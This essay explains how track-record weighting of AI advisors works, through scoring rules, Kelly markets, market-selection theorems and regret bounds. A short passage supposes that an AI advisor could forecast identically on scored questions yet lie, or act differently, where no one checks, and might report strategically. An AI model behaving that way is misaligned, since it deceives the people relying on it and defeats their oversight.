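# Weighting AI advisors by their track records: does it select trustworthy ones?

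## How a record of past accuracy is turned into influence

Performance weighting gives forecasters more influence over a joint judgement the more accurate their past forecasts were. In betting markets, traders whose probabilities are accurate tend to win money from the others, and traders with more money move the price further. Weighting algorithms score each forecaster on questions whose answers are known, then average the new forecasts, giving larger weights to the better scorers. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists developed much of the theory with gamblers, investors and human experts in mind. People now apply it to AI systems, where the question is whether a good record identifies systems that deserve trust.

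That question already comes up in office software. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a mode called Model Council, which puts one research question to a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree and diverge, and then has to choose one report or merge them. Forecasters have more models to choose from. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) worked with 70 language-model forecasters answering questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores predictions about future events once the outcomes are known. Companies that use AI evaluators (models that grade the output of other models) have to decide which grader to believe when the grades conflict. Registries and marketplaces for AI agents have also begun to collect ratings and compute reputation scores from past behaviour, as Zhang, Liu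 and colleagues (2026) describe in *MiniRep*.

No default for using several advisors is obviously safe. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) reports that a large body of research finds combined forecasts typically more accurate than individual ones, and that many organisations combine forecasts without looking at past performance, partly because the data are hard to collect. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which reports a tournament in which people and models judged business ventures, found that averaging in more evaluators usually reduced accuracy. The best human paired with the best model did worse than the model alone.

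An *advisor* is any forecaster, trader, AI model or AI evaluator whose output someone combines with the output of others. Its *track record* is the set of scores it has earned on questions with known answers (for example, twenty forecasts with an average score of 0.15). The correct answer to such a question is the *ground truth*. An advisor's *weight* is its share of influence on the combined forecast. If one advisor has weight 0.75 and gives a probability of 0.8, and another has weight 0.25 and gives 0.4, the combined forecast is 0.7.

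### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. (Some authors add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.)

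The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. The log score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 0.99 to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible 1. The log score for the same forecast is −4.6. Log scores have no lower limit, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong scores minus infinity.

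Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory, and calls a rule strictly proper if only the honest report achieves the best expected score. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability gets an expected Brier score of 0.21 by reporting 0.7, and reporting 0.9 worsens it to 0.25. A rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to what happened would instead reward exaggeration, because the same forecaster can expect 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from claiming certainty.

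*Relative entropy* is the average log score that a forecaster loses by using a wrong probability instead of the true one. If the truth is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.5, the loss is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.236 − 0.153 ≈ 0.082.

It is zero only for a forecast that equals the truth.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters answered exactly the same questions. This problem often arises in rankings of AI models. A forecaster who correctly gives each fair coin flip a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A mediocre forecaster who gives an 80% chance to events that happen 95% of the time gets about 0.07, a much better score despite showing less skill.

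### From scores to weights

The oldest way to turn a record into weights is Bayes' rule. Suppose one advisor has the true probabilities, but nobody knows which one. Each advisor starts with a weight equal to the probability that it is the one. After each question, Bayes' rule multiplies each advisor's weight by the probability that the advisor gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. After many questions, an advisor's weight is its starting weight times the exponential of its total log score, rescaled. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) note in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* that exponential weights, a standard algorithm from computer science, can be read as Bayesian learning when it is run on log scores with a learning rate of one.

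Designers of AI systems also use looser methods. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol in which AI agents vote on what goes into a shared knowledge base. Each agent starts with one good mark and one bad mark. It gains a good mark when its contribution is accepted or it votes with the winning side, and a bad mark when its contribution is rejected, it votes with the losing side, or it is sanctioned. These marks help determine the agent's voting weight, which has a minimum and a maximum. The formulas come from Bayesian updating, but the marks partly measure agreement with the group, so an agent that is right when the majority is wrong loses influence.

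### From bets to weights

The betting approach starts with *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who gets tips over a noisy wire and can bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, reinvesting the winnings. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected wealth, but it ends in ruin with probability one, because the gambler loses everything the first time a tip is wrong. Kelly proposed choosing the stake that maximises the expected *logarithm* of wealth instead. Wealth multiplies from bet to bet, so its logarithm is a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of how people value money.

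*Kelly betting* means staking the fraction of wealth that gives the highest expected growth rate. On an even-money bet that wins 70% of the time, the fraction is 40%. A bettor who correctly believes the chance of winning is 70% but stakes everything each time has less than a 3% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

Under the Kelly rule, a bettor who can back every outcome, with no cut taken by the house, divides their money among the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities and ignores the posted odds. Easley and colleagues say such an agent "bets its beliefs". This rule implies, in three short steps, that a market of Kelly bettors carries out Bayes' rule. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves the same result in a slightly different way.

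Suppose bettor *i* holds a fraction wᵢ of all the money in the market (its *wealth share*) and believes the event has probability pᵢ. A "yes" contract costs m and pays 1 if the event happens. A "no" contract costs 1 − m and pays 1 if it doesn't.

1. The bettor spends pᵢwᵢ on "yes" contracts and so holds pᵢwᵢ/m of them. If the event happens, that is the bettor's new wealth: the old wealth times pᵢ/m. If it doesn't, the old wealth is multiplied by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m).
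2. The market operator keeps nothing, so the total is still 1 after the event. Hence Σ pᵢwᵢ/m = 1, which gives m = Σ pᵢwᵢ. The price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.
3. Put that price back into the first step. After the event happens, bettor *i* holds pᵢwᵢ / Σ pⱼwⱼ of the money. This is Bayes' rule, with the old wealth share as the prior probability that *i* is right and the new one as the posterior.

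A participant's share of the wealth in such a market therefore equals the weight a statistician would compute from log scores, given the same starting weights. This holds even if no participant knows Bayes' rule or changes their mind.

The match holds only if the bettors take the price as given, learn nothing from it, reinvest their winnings, and bet the Kelly amount. Kelly describes a gambler who cannot reinvest because his wife allows him one dollar a week and no use of past winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected payoff, and his record of winnings is no longer a sum of log scores. The match is also specific to the log score. If an algorithm instead multiplied weights by the exponential of minus the Brier score, then after one event that happened, an advisor who had said 0.7 would gain on one who had said 0.5 by a factor of 1.17, compared with 1.4 in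 the Kelly market. Beygelzimer and colleagues leave open whether some other market design would do for squared error what this one does for log loss.

Many real bettors stake only part of the Kelly amount, because full Kelly betting makes their wealth swing widely. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a bettor who stakes a fraction λ of it behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is a weighted average of the first bettor's belief, with weight λ, and the market's. The price is then an average of bettors' beliefs weighted by wealth times λ, so a bettor's influence depends on how confidently they bet as well as on their record.

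### A worked example

Two Kelly bettors, A and B, each start with half of the money. They bet on a long series of similar events, each with a true probability of 0.7. A always puts the probability at 0.7, and B always puts it at 0.5. The first price is the average of their beliefs, 0.6. At that price, A's Kelly bet is a quarter of A's wealth on "yes", and B's is a sixth of B's wealth on "no".

| After the first event | It happens | It does not happen |
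|---|---|---|
| A's wealth multiplies by | 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17 | 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 |
| B's wealth multiplies by | 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 | 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 |
| A's new wealth share | 0.583 | 0.375 |
| Next price | 0.617 | 0.575 |

The price changes after every bet, but it cancels out of the ratio of A's wealth to B's. That ratio is multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 when the event happens and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 when it doesn't. Its logarithm therefore grows by an average of 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or 0.082 per bet, which is the relative entropy of B's forecast from the section on scoring. In general, as Easley and colleagues show for bettors with fixed beliefs, the long-run rate is B's relative entropy minus A's, and here A's is zero. Over 100 bets the logarithm grows by about 8.2, so a typical run ends with A holding about e^8.2, or roughly 3,700, times as much as B, and with a price very close to 0.7.

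Even if A had begun with only 1% of the money, it would typically need only about 56 bets to draw level.

After only ten bets, though, B has about a 35% chance of being ahead, which happens whenever six or fewer of the ten events occur. After 100 bets, that chance falls to about 2%. These two advisors differ a lot, so it takes much longer to tell closer rivals apart.

In a similar simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave equal wealth to 100 Kelly bettors, each with a fixed, randomly chosen belief about the probability of an event. The true probability was 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the market price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. After 15 rounds, though, the event had happened ten times, and the richest bettors, who had the best record in the market, wrongly believed its probability was about two-thirds.

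The combined forecast's performance along the way is usually measured by *regret*, which is a method's total loss minus the total loss of the best single advisor, or the best fixed strategy, in hindsight. If the first event in the example happens, the market price of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.51 and A's forecast has a log loss of 0.36, so the market's regret after one round is 0.15. Some theorems bound regret for any sequence of outcomes, and others establish which traders *survive*, meaning that their share of the wealth does not shrink to zero.

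### What exactly converges

In the example, the price approaches the truth and the money goes to the advisor who knew it. Because both happen together, it is easy to conflate three claims that need not all be true.

Weighting AI advisors by past accuracy can have two separate results. The combined forecast may become accurate, and the most accurate advisor may end up with the most weight. Suppose one advisor always says 0.3 and another always says 0.7 about events with a true probability of 0.5. Their plain average is exactly right, but neither advisor is, so no weighting can identify a correct one. Peng and colleagues found related evidence in language models. They took 16 groups of forecasters, set aside the most accurate one in each, and combined pairs of the rest with weights fitted on separate data. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the most accurate single model. Each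 group had about seventy pairs on average, so some of these results may be due to chance, but they suggest that the advisor with the best record need not be the most useful.

The remaining claim is that the top-weighted advisor is trustworthy, which is different from being accurate. Accuracy is being right on scored questions, while trustworthiness is being reliable and honest where nobody has scored the advisor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trusting someone as relying on them to be competent to do something and willing to do it. A track record is mainly evidence of competence on the kind of question it covers. The factor pᵢ/m contains only a stated probability and a price, and the outcome determines which version of it applies. Two advisors who start with the same weight and give the same forecasts on every scored question therefore end up with the same weight, even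 if one of them would lie whenever the answer would never be known.

That logical point leaves open how often accuracy and trustworthiness go together in practice. An advisor could earn a high weight without being worth heeding for several reasons. A worse forecaster can come out ahead by luck, over ten bets or many more. Where influence comes from money, risk appetite also matters, and Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a Kelly bettor may accumulate wealth despite a worse prediction record if the better forecasters size their bets badly. Advisors may also have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same questions and often in the same way, so many high weights can rest on one mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine AI judges carried only about two independent votes' worth of information, and that weighting by accuracy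 barely helped. Advisors may report strategically if the scheme is not *incentive-compatible*, that is, if honesty is not each participant's best choice. Basing the scheme on a proper score does not guarantee incentive compatibility, since Gneiting and Raftery note that common ways of rescaling proper scores generally make them improper. Finally, advisors may act differently on tasks that nobody checks, or do worse after a *distribution shift*, a change between the questions that earned the record and the questions on which someone now wants advice.

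## Theorems on markets: when wealth goes to accurate traders and when it does not

Economists relied on the idea that markets reward accurate people long before they worked out when it is true. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that firms need not know how to maximise profit, because competition removes the ones that lose money, whatever their reasoning. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Alchian was more careful about how much competition can achieve, and compared it to a race, which somebody wins "even if all the competitors loaf". *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how later writers extended the argument from firms to investors. In 1964 Paul Cootner wrote that traders who forecast better than average would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", and so bring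 prices closer to the true value.

Economists now call this the *market selection hypothesis*. Friedman often gets the credit for it, but in *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) argue that he shouldn't. They distinguish selection from two other ways a market could forecast well. Traders' opposite errors might cancel out in the price, or traders might learn from prices what other people know. Most of the theorems in this section leave out learning from prices and cover only which traders gain or lose wealth, which makes them a fair model of weighting by track record.

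### The survival index

Blume and Easley (1992) showed that if all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth (the Kelly bettors described earlier) end up with everything. But if nobody bets that way, the richest traders need not be the most accurate. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, removed this exception by letting traders choose how much to save. Among traders who discount the future at the same rate, the accurate ones then prosper and the inaccurate ones lose their wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto optimal allocation, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

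*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) sets out a simple version of the model. A finite number of traders live forever and trade claims on a single good. At each date one of several possible states occurs, with the same probabilities every time. For every state, traders can buy a security that pays one unit if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. The market is therefore *complete*, meaning that traders can bet for or against any state. The total supply of the good stays within fixed limits. Each trader has a belief about the probabilities, a utility function, and a *discount factor* β between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of consumption once for each period the trader has to wait for it.

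A trader's fate then depends on one number, the *survival index*:

s = log β − (relative entropy of the trader's belief from the truth).

Any trader with a lower index than another trader vanishes. The formula for the index does not include attitude to risk, which is surprising because bold and cautious traders bet very differently.

The proof shows why it drops out. Traders buy claims on a particular future until the last unit is worth its price to them. That worth is the product of the discounting up to that date, the probability the trader gave to the events leading there, and the trader's marginal utility (the value of one more unit of consumption). Everyone faces the same prices, so for any two traders these products stay in a fixed ratio. If A gave the actual events a much higher probability than B did, B's marginal utility must be much higher than A's. By the law of large numbers,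 the logarithm of the ratio between their marginal utilities grows each period by the difference between their survival indices. A's marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because A can never consume more than the limited total. B's must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if B's consumption shrinks to nothing. The shape of B's utility function affects only how fast this happens, so a more cautious B still loses its wealth, but more slowly.

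Patience does matter, and can outweigh accuracy. Suppose events have a true probability of 0.7. Trader A believes 0.7 and has a discount factor of 0.90, so A's index is log 0.90, or −0.105. Trader B believes 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.99, so B's index is −0.010 − 0.082, or −0.092, which is higher. A's share of wealth goes to zero despite A's correct belief, because A consumes too much of the winnings, and the price converges to B's mistaken 0.5. Ordinary weighting algorithms don't have this distortion because they involve no consumption.

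Even when traders are equally patient, the price ends up only as accurate as the best trader's belief. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, and two equally patient traders believe 0.35 and 0.7. The trader who believes 0.35 is closer to the truth in relative entropy, so that trader ends up with all the money and the price moves to 0.35. A plain average of the two beliefs would have been 0.525. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that a market which selects its most accurate trader loses any accuracy it could have gained from opposite biases cancelling out.

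If the two beliefs are 0.3 and 0.7, the traders are equally wrong, and neither vanishes. The logarithm of their wealth ratio moves up or down at random by 0.85 with each event. After 100 events one of them typically holds hundreds of times as much money as the other, and would look like a clear winner to someone who saw the market on only that day. But the lead changes infinitely often, and the price keeps swinging between 0.3 and 0.7.

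### Which learners survive

Blume and Easley also studied traders who revise their beliefs. They found that when Bayesians have equal discount factors and each considers a continuous range of models that includes the truth, all of them eventually learn the truth, but those with more unknown numbers to estimate still vanish. Each unknown number lowers a learner's total log score by about half the logarithm of *t* after *t* observations. A Bayesian with three unknowns therefore falls behind a Bayesian with one by a factor that grows roughly in proportion to *t*. This decline is far slower than the exponential decline of a trader with a fixed mistake, but it never stops. A trader who considers more possibilities therefore loses ground, even if that breadth would have been valuable had the world turned out differently.

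Easley and colleagues restate such results in terms of regret. Their traders consume nothing and reinvest everything in a complete market. At every date, the logarithm of the ratio between two traders' wealth exactly equals the difference between their regrets, plus a constant for their starting wealth. This directly implies their survival theorem, that a trader survives if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's.

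That is much stricter than the usual standard in computer science, where an algorithm counts as successful if its regret per round shrinks to zero. (The next section covers the bounds that such algorithms achieve.) Suppose an algorithm has total regret of log *T* after *T* rounds. After a million rounds, its regret per round is only about 0.000014. But its wealth relative to a competitor with constant regret falls like 1/*T*, to around a millionth of its starting value. Even when two algorithms both have logarithmic regret, the wealth share of the one with the larger coefficient shrinks to zero.

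A Bayesian trader can achieve constant regret if it considers a finite list of models that includes the truth. Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the best fixed strategy in hindsight fits the accidents of the particular sequence. With two possible outcomes, this regret is about one half on average, however long the market runs. The Bayesian stays within a constant of this because its wealth equals the average of what its models would have earned by betting alone, weighted by their prior probabilities. If the prior gave the true model a probability of one quarter, the Bayesian always has at least a quarter of the wealth it would have had by knowing the truth from the start.

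The same reasoning implies that early differences can last forever. Easley and colleagues simulated two Bayesian traders, one with three candidate models and the other with the same three plus a fourth. Both sets included the true model. The traders started with equal wealth, and each spread its prior evenly over its models. Their prior probabilities for the true model were therefore 1/3 and 1/4, so in the long run their wealth settles at a ratio of 4 to 3. By then the two make identical forecasts, and the remaining difference in wealth comes from one having learned faster early on.

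### When a learner is slightly wrong

The result reverses if the Bayesian's list of models omits the true one. The Bayesian then converges to the nearest model on the list and stays there, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Its share of wealth falls to zero against any *no-regret* learner, meaning one whose average regret goes to zero, even if that learner knew much less at the start.

How long this takes depends on the size of the error and on the competitor's regret. If the Bayesian settles on a probability that is off by ε, it loses at least about 2ε² in log score per round. Easley and colleagues show that it can keep half the wealth for on the order of 1/ε² rounds against a competitor with constant regret, and 1/ε⁴ rounds against one whose regret grows like √*T*. For an error of one percentage point, the second case is roughly 25 million rounds. The theorem holds asymptotically,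 but a few hundred questions are too few to see its effect when weighting advisors.

Their simulation of this case used events with a true probability of 0.7. The setup favoured the no-regret learner, because only it had 0.7 among its options, while the Bayesian's nearest model was 0.8. In the second half of a million rounds, the no-regret learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. But during the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian still held half the wealth about half the time.

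Slightly inaccurate updating is as damaging as a wrong list. Suppose the Bayesian has the right model but in each round gives the new evidence slightly too much or too little weight relative to its prior, with equal chance. Although the errors average out to zero, the learner gradually forgets on a typical run, because scaling old evidence down by 10% and then up by 10% leaves 99% of it. With errors of that size, any piece of evidence loses half its force after about 140 rounds. The learner's beliefs keep fluctuating with recent events and never converge, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

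A standard Bayesian also adapts slowly when the world changes. Suppose there are two candidate models, 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.7 is true for the first 1,000 rounds and 0.3 after that. By the time of the change, the evidence against 0.3 is so strong that the learner needs roughly another 1,000 rounds to undo it. Easley and colleagues propose adding 1/*t*² to every model's weight after the Bayesian update in round *t*, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. In the example, this stops the weight on 0.3 from falling below about one in a million, and the learner recovers in about 40 rounds. Regret remains constant with high probability if there is no shift, and grows only logarithmically if there is a fixed number of shifts between models on the list.

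This doesn't help a learner whose list lacks the truth. For such a learner, they suggest running a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian and comparing their total log scores. The investor follows the Bayesian until it falls behind by more than a threshold that grows a little faster than √*t*, then switches permanently to the no-regret algorithm. If the truth was on the list, the chance of a mistaken switch over *T* rounds is at most 1/*T*, and expected regret stays constant. If it wasn't, the investor's regret is still at most roughly √*T*. That avoids the worst outcome, but by the survival theorem the investor would still vanish against someone who knew the truth.

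Neither remedy requires knowing in advance whether the world will change or the list is wrong. Both can protect a weighting scheme against such mistakes, though this has a drawback. Someone weighting AI models could do the same by keeping a small weight on models that have done badly, so that those models can regain weight if conditions change.

### When accurate traders lose

Risk attitude is irrelevant to survival only for traders who plan their saving and betting optimally, in a market whose prices respond to trading. It can affect the survival of traders who follow fixed rules. If a market offers even odds on events with a true probability of 0.6, the Kelly stake for a trader who knows this probability is 20% of wealth.

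| Trader | Average growth in log wealth per bet | Typical wealth after 1,000 bets, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.6, stakes 20% | 0.020 | about 560 million |
| Believes 0.6, stakes 40% | −0.002 | about 0.09 |
| Believes 0.55, stakes 10% | 0.015 | about 3.4 million |

The trader who stakes 40% loses most of the money despite having perfect beliefs, while the trader who wrongly believes 0.55 gets rich. Like Kelly's gambler who bets everything, the over-bettor has the highest expected wealth of the three, growing by 8% per bet. A Kelly bettor who believed 0.7 would also stake 40% at even odds, so the over-bettor ends up with the same wealth as someone who held that belief. Wealth depends on the accuracy of the belief implied by a trader's bets, which may differ from the forecast the trader would state.

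Differences in saving can also keep wealth from going to accurate traders. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, where traders follow given rules for saving and investing, a trader is certain to win if they save at least as large a fraction of their wealth as anyone else and divide those savings according to the true probabilities. A trader with correct beliefs who saves less, or prefers a different mix of risks, can lose everything to someone whose rule has no rational basis.

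In an *incomplete* market, traders cannot bet on every outcome, so an accurate trader may have no way to profit from someone else's mistake. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset, which one trader correctly expects to double in value each period and another wrongly expects to triple. Both want to own it, and neither can bet against the other. With the preferences in the example, the optimist saves 37.5% of wealth each period and the accurate trader 25%, because saving looks more worthwhile to the optimist. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by a factor of 1.5 each period. After ten periods from an equal start, the accurate trader has under 2% of their combined wealth. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the example, but it does show the effect of the missing bet, since a security that let traders bet on the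 disputed return would reverse the outcome in a suitably adjusted version.

Correct beliefs combined with logarithmic utility are an advantage even in incomplete markets, as Sandroni points out in work that Blume and Easley summarise. This is some reassurance about algorithms that multiply each advisor's weight by the probability the advisor gave to what happened, since these algorithms imitate bettors with logarithmic utility.

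*Growth* makes traders' attitudes to risk matter again. The proof of the survival index assumed a ceiling on total consumption. Without one, marginal utility can fall toward zero, and cautious traders in a growing economy may save less because they already expect to be richer later. Economists measure caution by *relative risk aversion*, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley show that when each trader's risk aversion is constant, the index gains an extra term equal to the growth rate times one minus the trader's risk aversion. Suppose the economy grows by 2% between events that each have a true probability of 0.7. This term lowers the index of an accurate trader with risk aversion of 3 by 0.04. An equally patient trader with logarithmic utility who believes the probability is 0.8 loses only 0.028 for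 the error, so this trader has the higher index and drives the accurate one out.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, studied how generally the hypothesis holds. They modeled two traders who have the same utility function and differ only in their beliefs. The more accurate trader wins if either total consumption or relative risk aversion has an upper bound. If neither does, the outcome depends on whether forecast errors accumulate faster than risk aversion grows. When risk aversion is very high, a small difference in consumption produces an enormous difference in marginal utility, so two traders can disagree more and more and still consume similar amounts. The paper's counterexamples suggest that the hypothesis does not hold under much broader conditions.

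They also distinguish survival from influence on prices. A trader whose share of consumption shrinks to zero can still disturb prices, because price impact depends on how much the share varies. An advisor's weight is therefore not always a reliable guide to its effect on a market, though it is a reliable guide to its effect on a simple weighted average.

The theorems also assume that the value of consumption today doesn't depend on consumption at other times. Borovička has studied *recursive preferences*, which drop this assumption. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) lists that work among the cases where the hypothesis fails.

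### Luck in large crowds

In 1991 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that *noise traders*, who trade on worthless information, might come to dominate a market. Their noise traders underestimate risk, so they take on too much of it and earn higher returns on average. They agreed that any one noise trader's share of wealth eventually falls, but argued that the wealth of a lucky few grows fast enough to raise the group's share.

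A simple example shows the appeal of this argument and the problem with it. Suppose 1,000 traders each bet all their money on a fair coin at even odds, ten times in a row. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving, so on average about one trader ends with 1,024 times the starting stake and the rest have nothing. The chance of at least one survivor is only 62%, but the group's expected wealth is unchanged. With infinitely many traders, there would always be winners, and the group would stay as rich as it began. But with 1,000 traders, the chance that anyone still has money after twenty tosses is about one in a thousand.

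Blume and Easley identify this as a mistake about the order of two limits. De Long and his co-authors in effect let the number of traders go to infinity first, and then time. Any real crowd has a fixed number of traders, and in Blume and Easley's version of the model the noise traders' share goes to zero over time. De Long and his co-authors also treated prices as set outside the model, so noise traders never moved prices against themselves as their share grew.

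This objection establishes who wins in the end, but it is little help to someone choosing an advisor after ten tosses. By then the surviving gambler has a perfect record and 1,024 times the original stake, while a skilled Kelly bettor with the 60% edge from the table above would typically be up by about 22%.

Massari shows that traders can win permanently through luck in an extreme case. Massari calls traders skilled if their beliefs keep up with the true probabilities, and lucky if they lack this skill but their beliefs happen to fit the sequence that occurs. Someone can always stay lucky forever if there is a continuum of kinds of trader, but nobody does if the number of kinds is finite.

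In the leading example, an urn starts with one red and one white ball. In each period somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the urn before each draw, so they know the exact probability of red. Each unskilled trader has a fixed belief about this probability, and together their beliefs cover every value from 0 to 1. No fixed belief stays correct, because the probability changes after every draw. Yet if relative risk aversion is below 1, the skilled traders as a group lose all their wealth.

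This happens for two reasons. First, the skilled group has no advantage in accuracy. The urn generates the same sequences as a process that picks a probability at random once, from 0 to 1, and uses it for every draw, so an even spread of fixed beliefs is collectively equivalent to a correct forecast. Second, the unskilled traders save more in aggregate, because each expects high returns on the sequences that only that trader considers likely. When risk aversion is one half, this difference in saving makes the skilled group's relative wealth fall roughly in proportion to 1/√*t*. Within the unskilled group, wealth shifts to the traders whose fixed belief matches the long-run frequency of red.

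Prices are still accurate, because after many draws the urn's composition is close to the frequency of red so far, and the richest unskilled traders are those who always believed in that frequency. The leading trader got there by chance, though, and would be no use with a new urn. This is a limiting case, since no actual group of advisors is a continuum, but it proves that a combined forecast can be accurate even when the advisors with the most weight have no skill.

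### From a better forecast to a profit

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) proves that accurate traders need not lose through bad betting if the market is liquid enough. For any strictly proper scoring rule, it constructs a betting strategy that has a positive expected profit in such a market whenever the forecast has a better expected score than the market price. The strategy uses only the forecast and the price, so the forecaster does not need to know the truth or whether the forecast beats the price.

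Their construction starts from a convex function *G*, which gives the expected score of a forecaster whose belief is correct. The number of contracts to hold on each outcome is the slope of *G* at the forecast minus its slope at the price. For the Brier score, this means holding twice the gap between forecast and price, with a negative number meaning a bet against the outcome. For the log score, it is the log of the forecast minus the log of the price. The expected profit then splits into three parts:

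expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The *score gap* is the forecast's expected score minus the price's, where a higher score is better. The *divergence* measures how far the forecast is from the price, and is positive whenever they differ. For the Brier score, it is the sum of the squared differences between them. The *liquidity loss* is the extra amount a trader pays because their own purchases push the price up. "Liquid enough" means that the divergence is at least as large as this loss.

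With only two outcomes, the guarantee is unsurprising. A forecast with a better Brier score than the price must be on the same side of the price as the truth, so any purchase on that side makes money on average if trading costs are small. With three or more outcomes, the mix of bets matters, and sensible methods can fail. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the price gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the forecast is 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the truth is 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Both the price and the forecast are far from the truth, but the forecast has the better Brier score. A Kelly bettor who relied on it would lose 28% of the stake on average, while the strategy built from the Brier score has a positive expected profit. The forecast is worse than the price on the log score, which governs Kelly betting, so whether a forecast is more accurate than the market can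 depend on how one measures accuracy. Gu and colleagues also prove that the Brier-based strategy is essentially the only one with this guarantee, apart from trivial changes such as scaling every bet.

Accuracy guarantees profit, but the formula shows why a trader who profits isn't necessarily accurate. The table below applies the Brier version of the formula to an event with a price of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.6. Each score is the sum of the squared gaps for both outcomes.

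| Forecast | Score gap | Divergence | Expected profit with no liquidity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (exactly right) | +0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.65 | +0.015 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| 0.90 | −0.160 | 0.320 | 0.160 |

All three forecasters bet on the right side and gain 0.10 per contract on average, but the worst one, who says 0.90, makes four times as much as the perfect one because they buy four times as many contracts. Traders here profit from disagreeing with the price in the right direction, however much they exaggerate the disagreement.

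The design of the market can change this. Some prediction markets use an *automated market maker*, a program that sells contracts at prices set by a formula. If the formula comes from the same scoring rule, the liquidity loss exactly cancels the divergence, so expected profit equals the score gap. The forecaster who says 0.90 would then lose 0.16 on average. This cancellation doesn't hold on the largest exchanges today, which match traders' offers with each other instead.

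A trader with a positive expected profit may still not survive, because survival also depends on how they size their bets. The forecaster who says 0.90 does well with small bets of a fixed size. As a Kelly bettor, the same person would stake 80% of their wealth each time at even odds and soon lose nearly all of it.

Finding out whether a profitable forecaster is accurate requires scoring the forecasts directly. When Gu and colleagues did this for AI models, one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market on the bets in question but still returned about 17% in simulated trading.

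## Theorems on reweighting algorithms: what they guarantee and on what conditions

A weighting algorithm scores forecasts directly, so an advisor's influence no longer depends on how much it saves or how boldly it bets. The bounds below also hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks after seeing the weights, whereas most of the market results assume that some fixed random process generates events.

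Computer scientists began to study this setting, *prediction with expert advice*, in the late 1980s. In each round, the advisors give forecasts and the algorithm combines them into one. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm and each advisor receive a *loss*, a score where lower is better. An algorithm can guarantee low *regret*, meaning a total loss not much above the best advisor's. It can't guarantee a low total loss because, as *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) points out, no method beats random guessing in the worst case.

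### Shrinking the weights of advisors who err

The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* starts with the case where the questions are yes-or-no and one unidentified advisor never errs. The algorithm follows the majority and drops every advisor that gets a question wrong. Each time the majority errs, the algorithm drops at least half of the remaining advisors, so with ten advisors it makes at most three mistakes. But if no advisor is perfect, this method can drop all of them.

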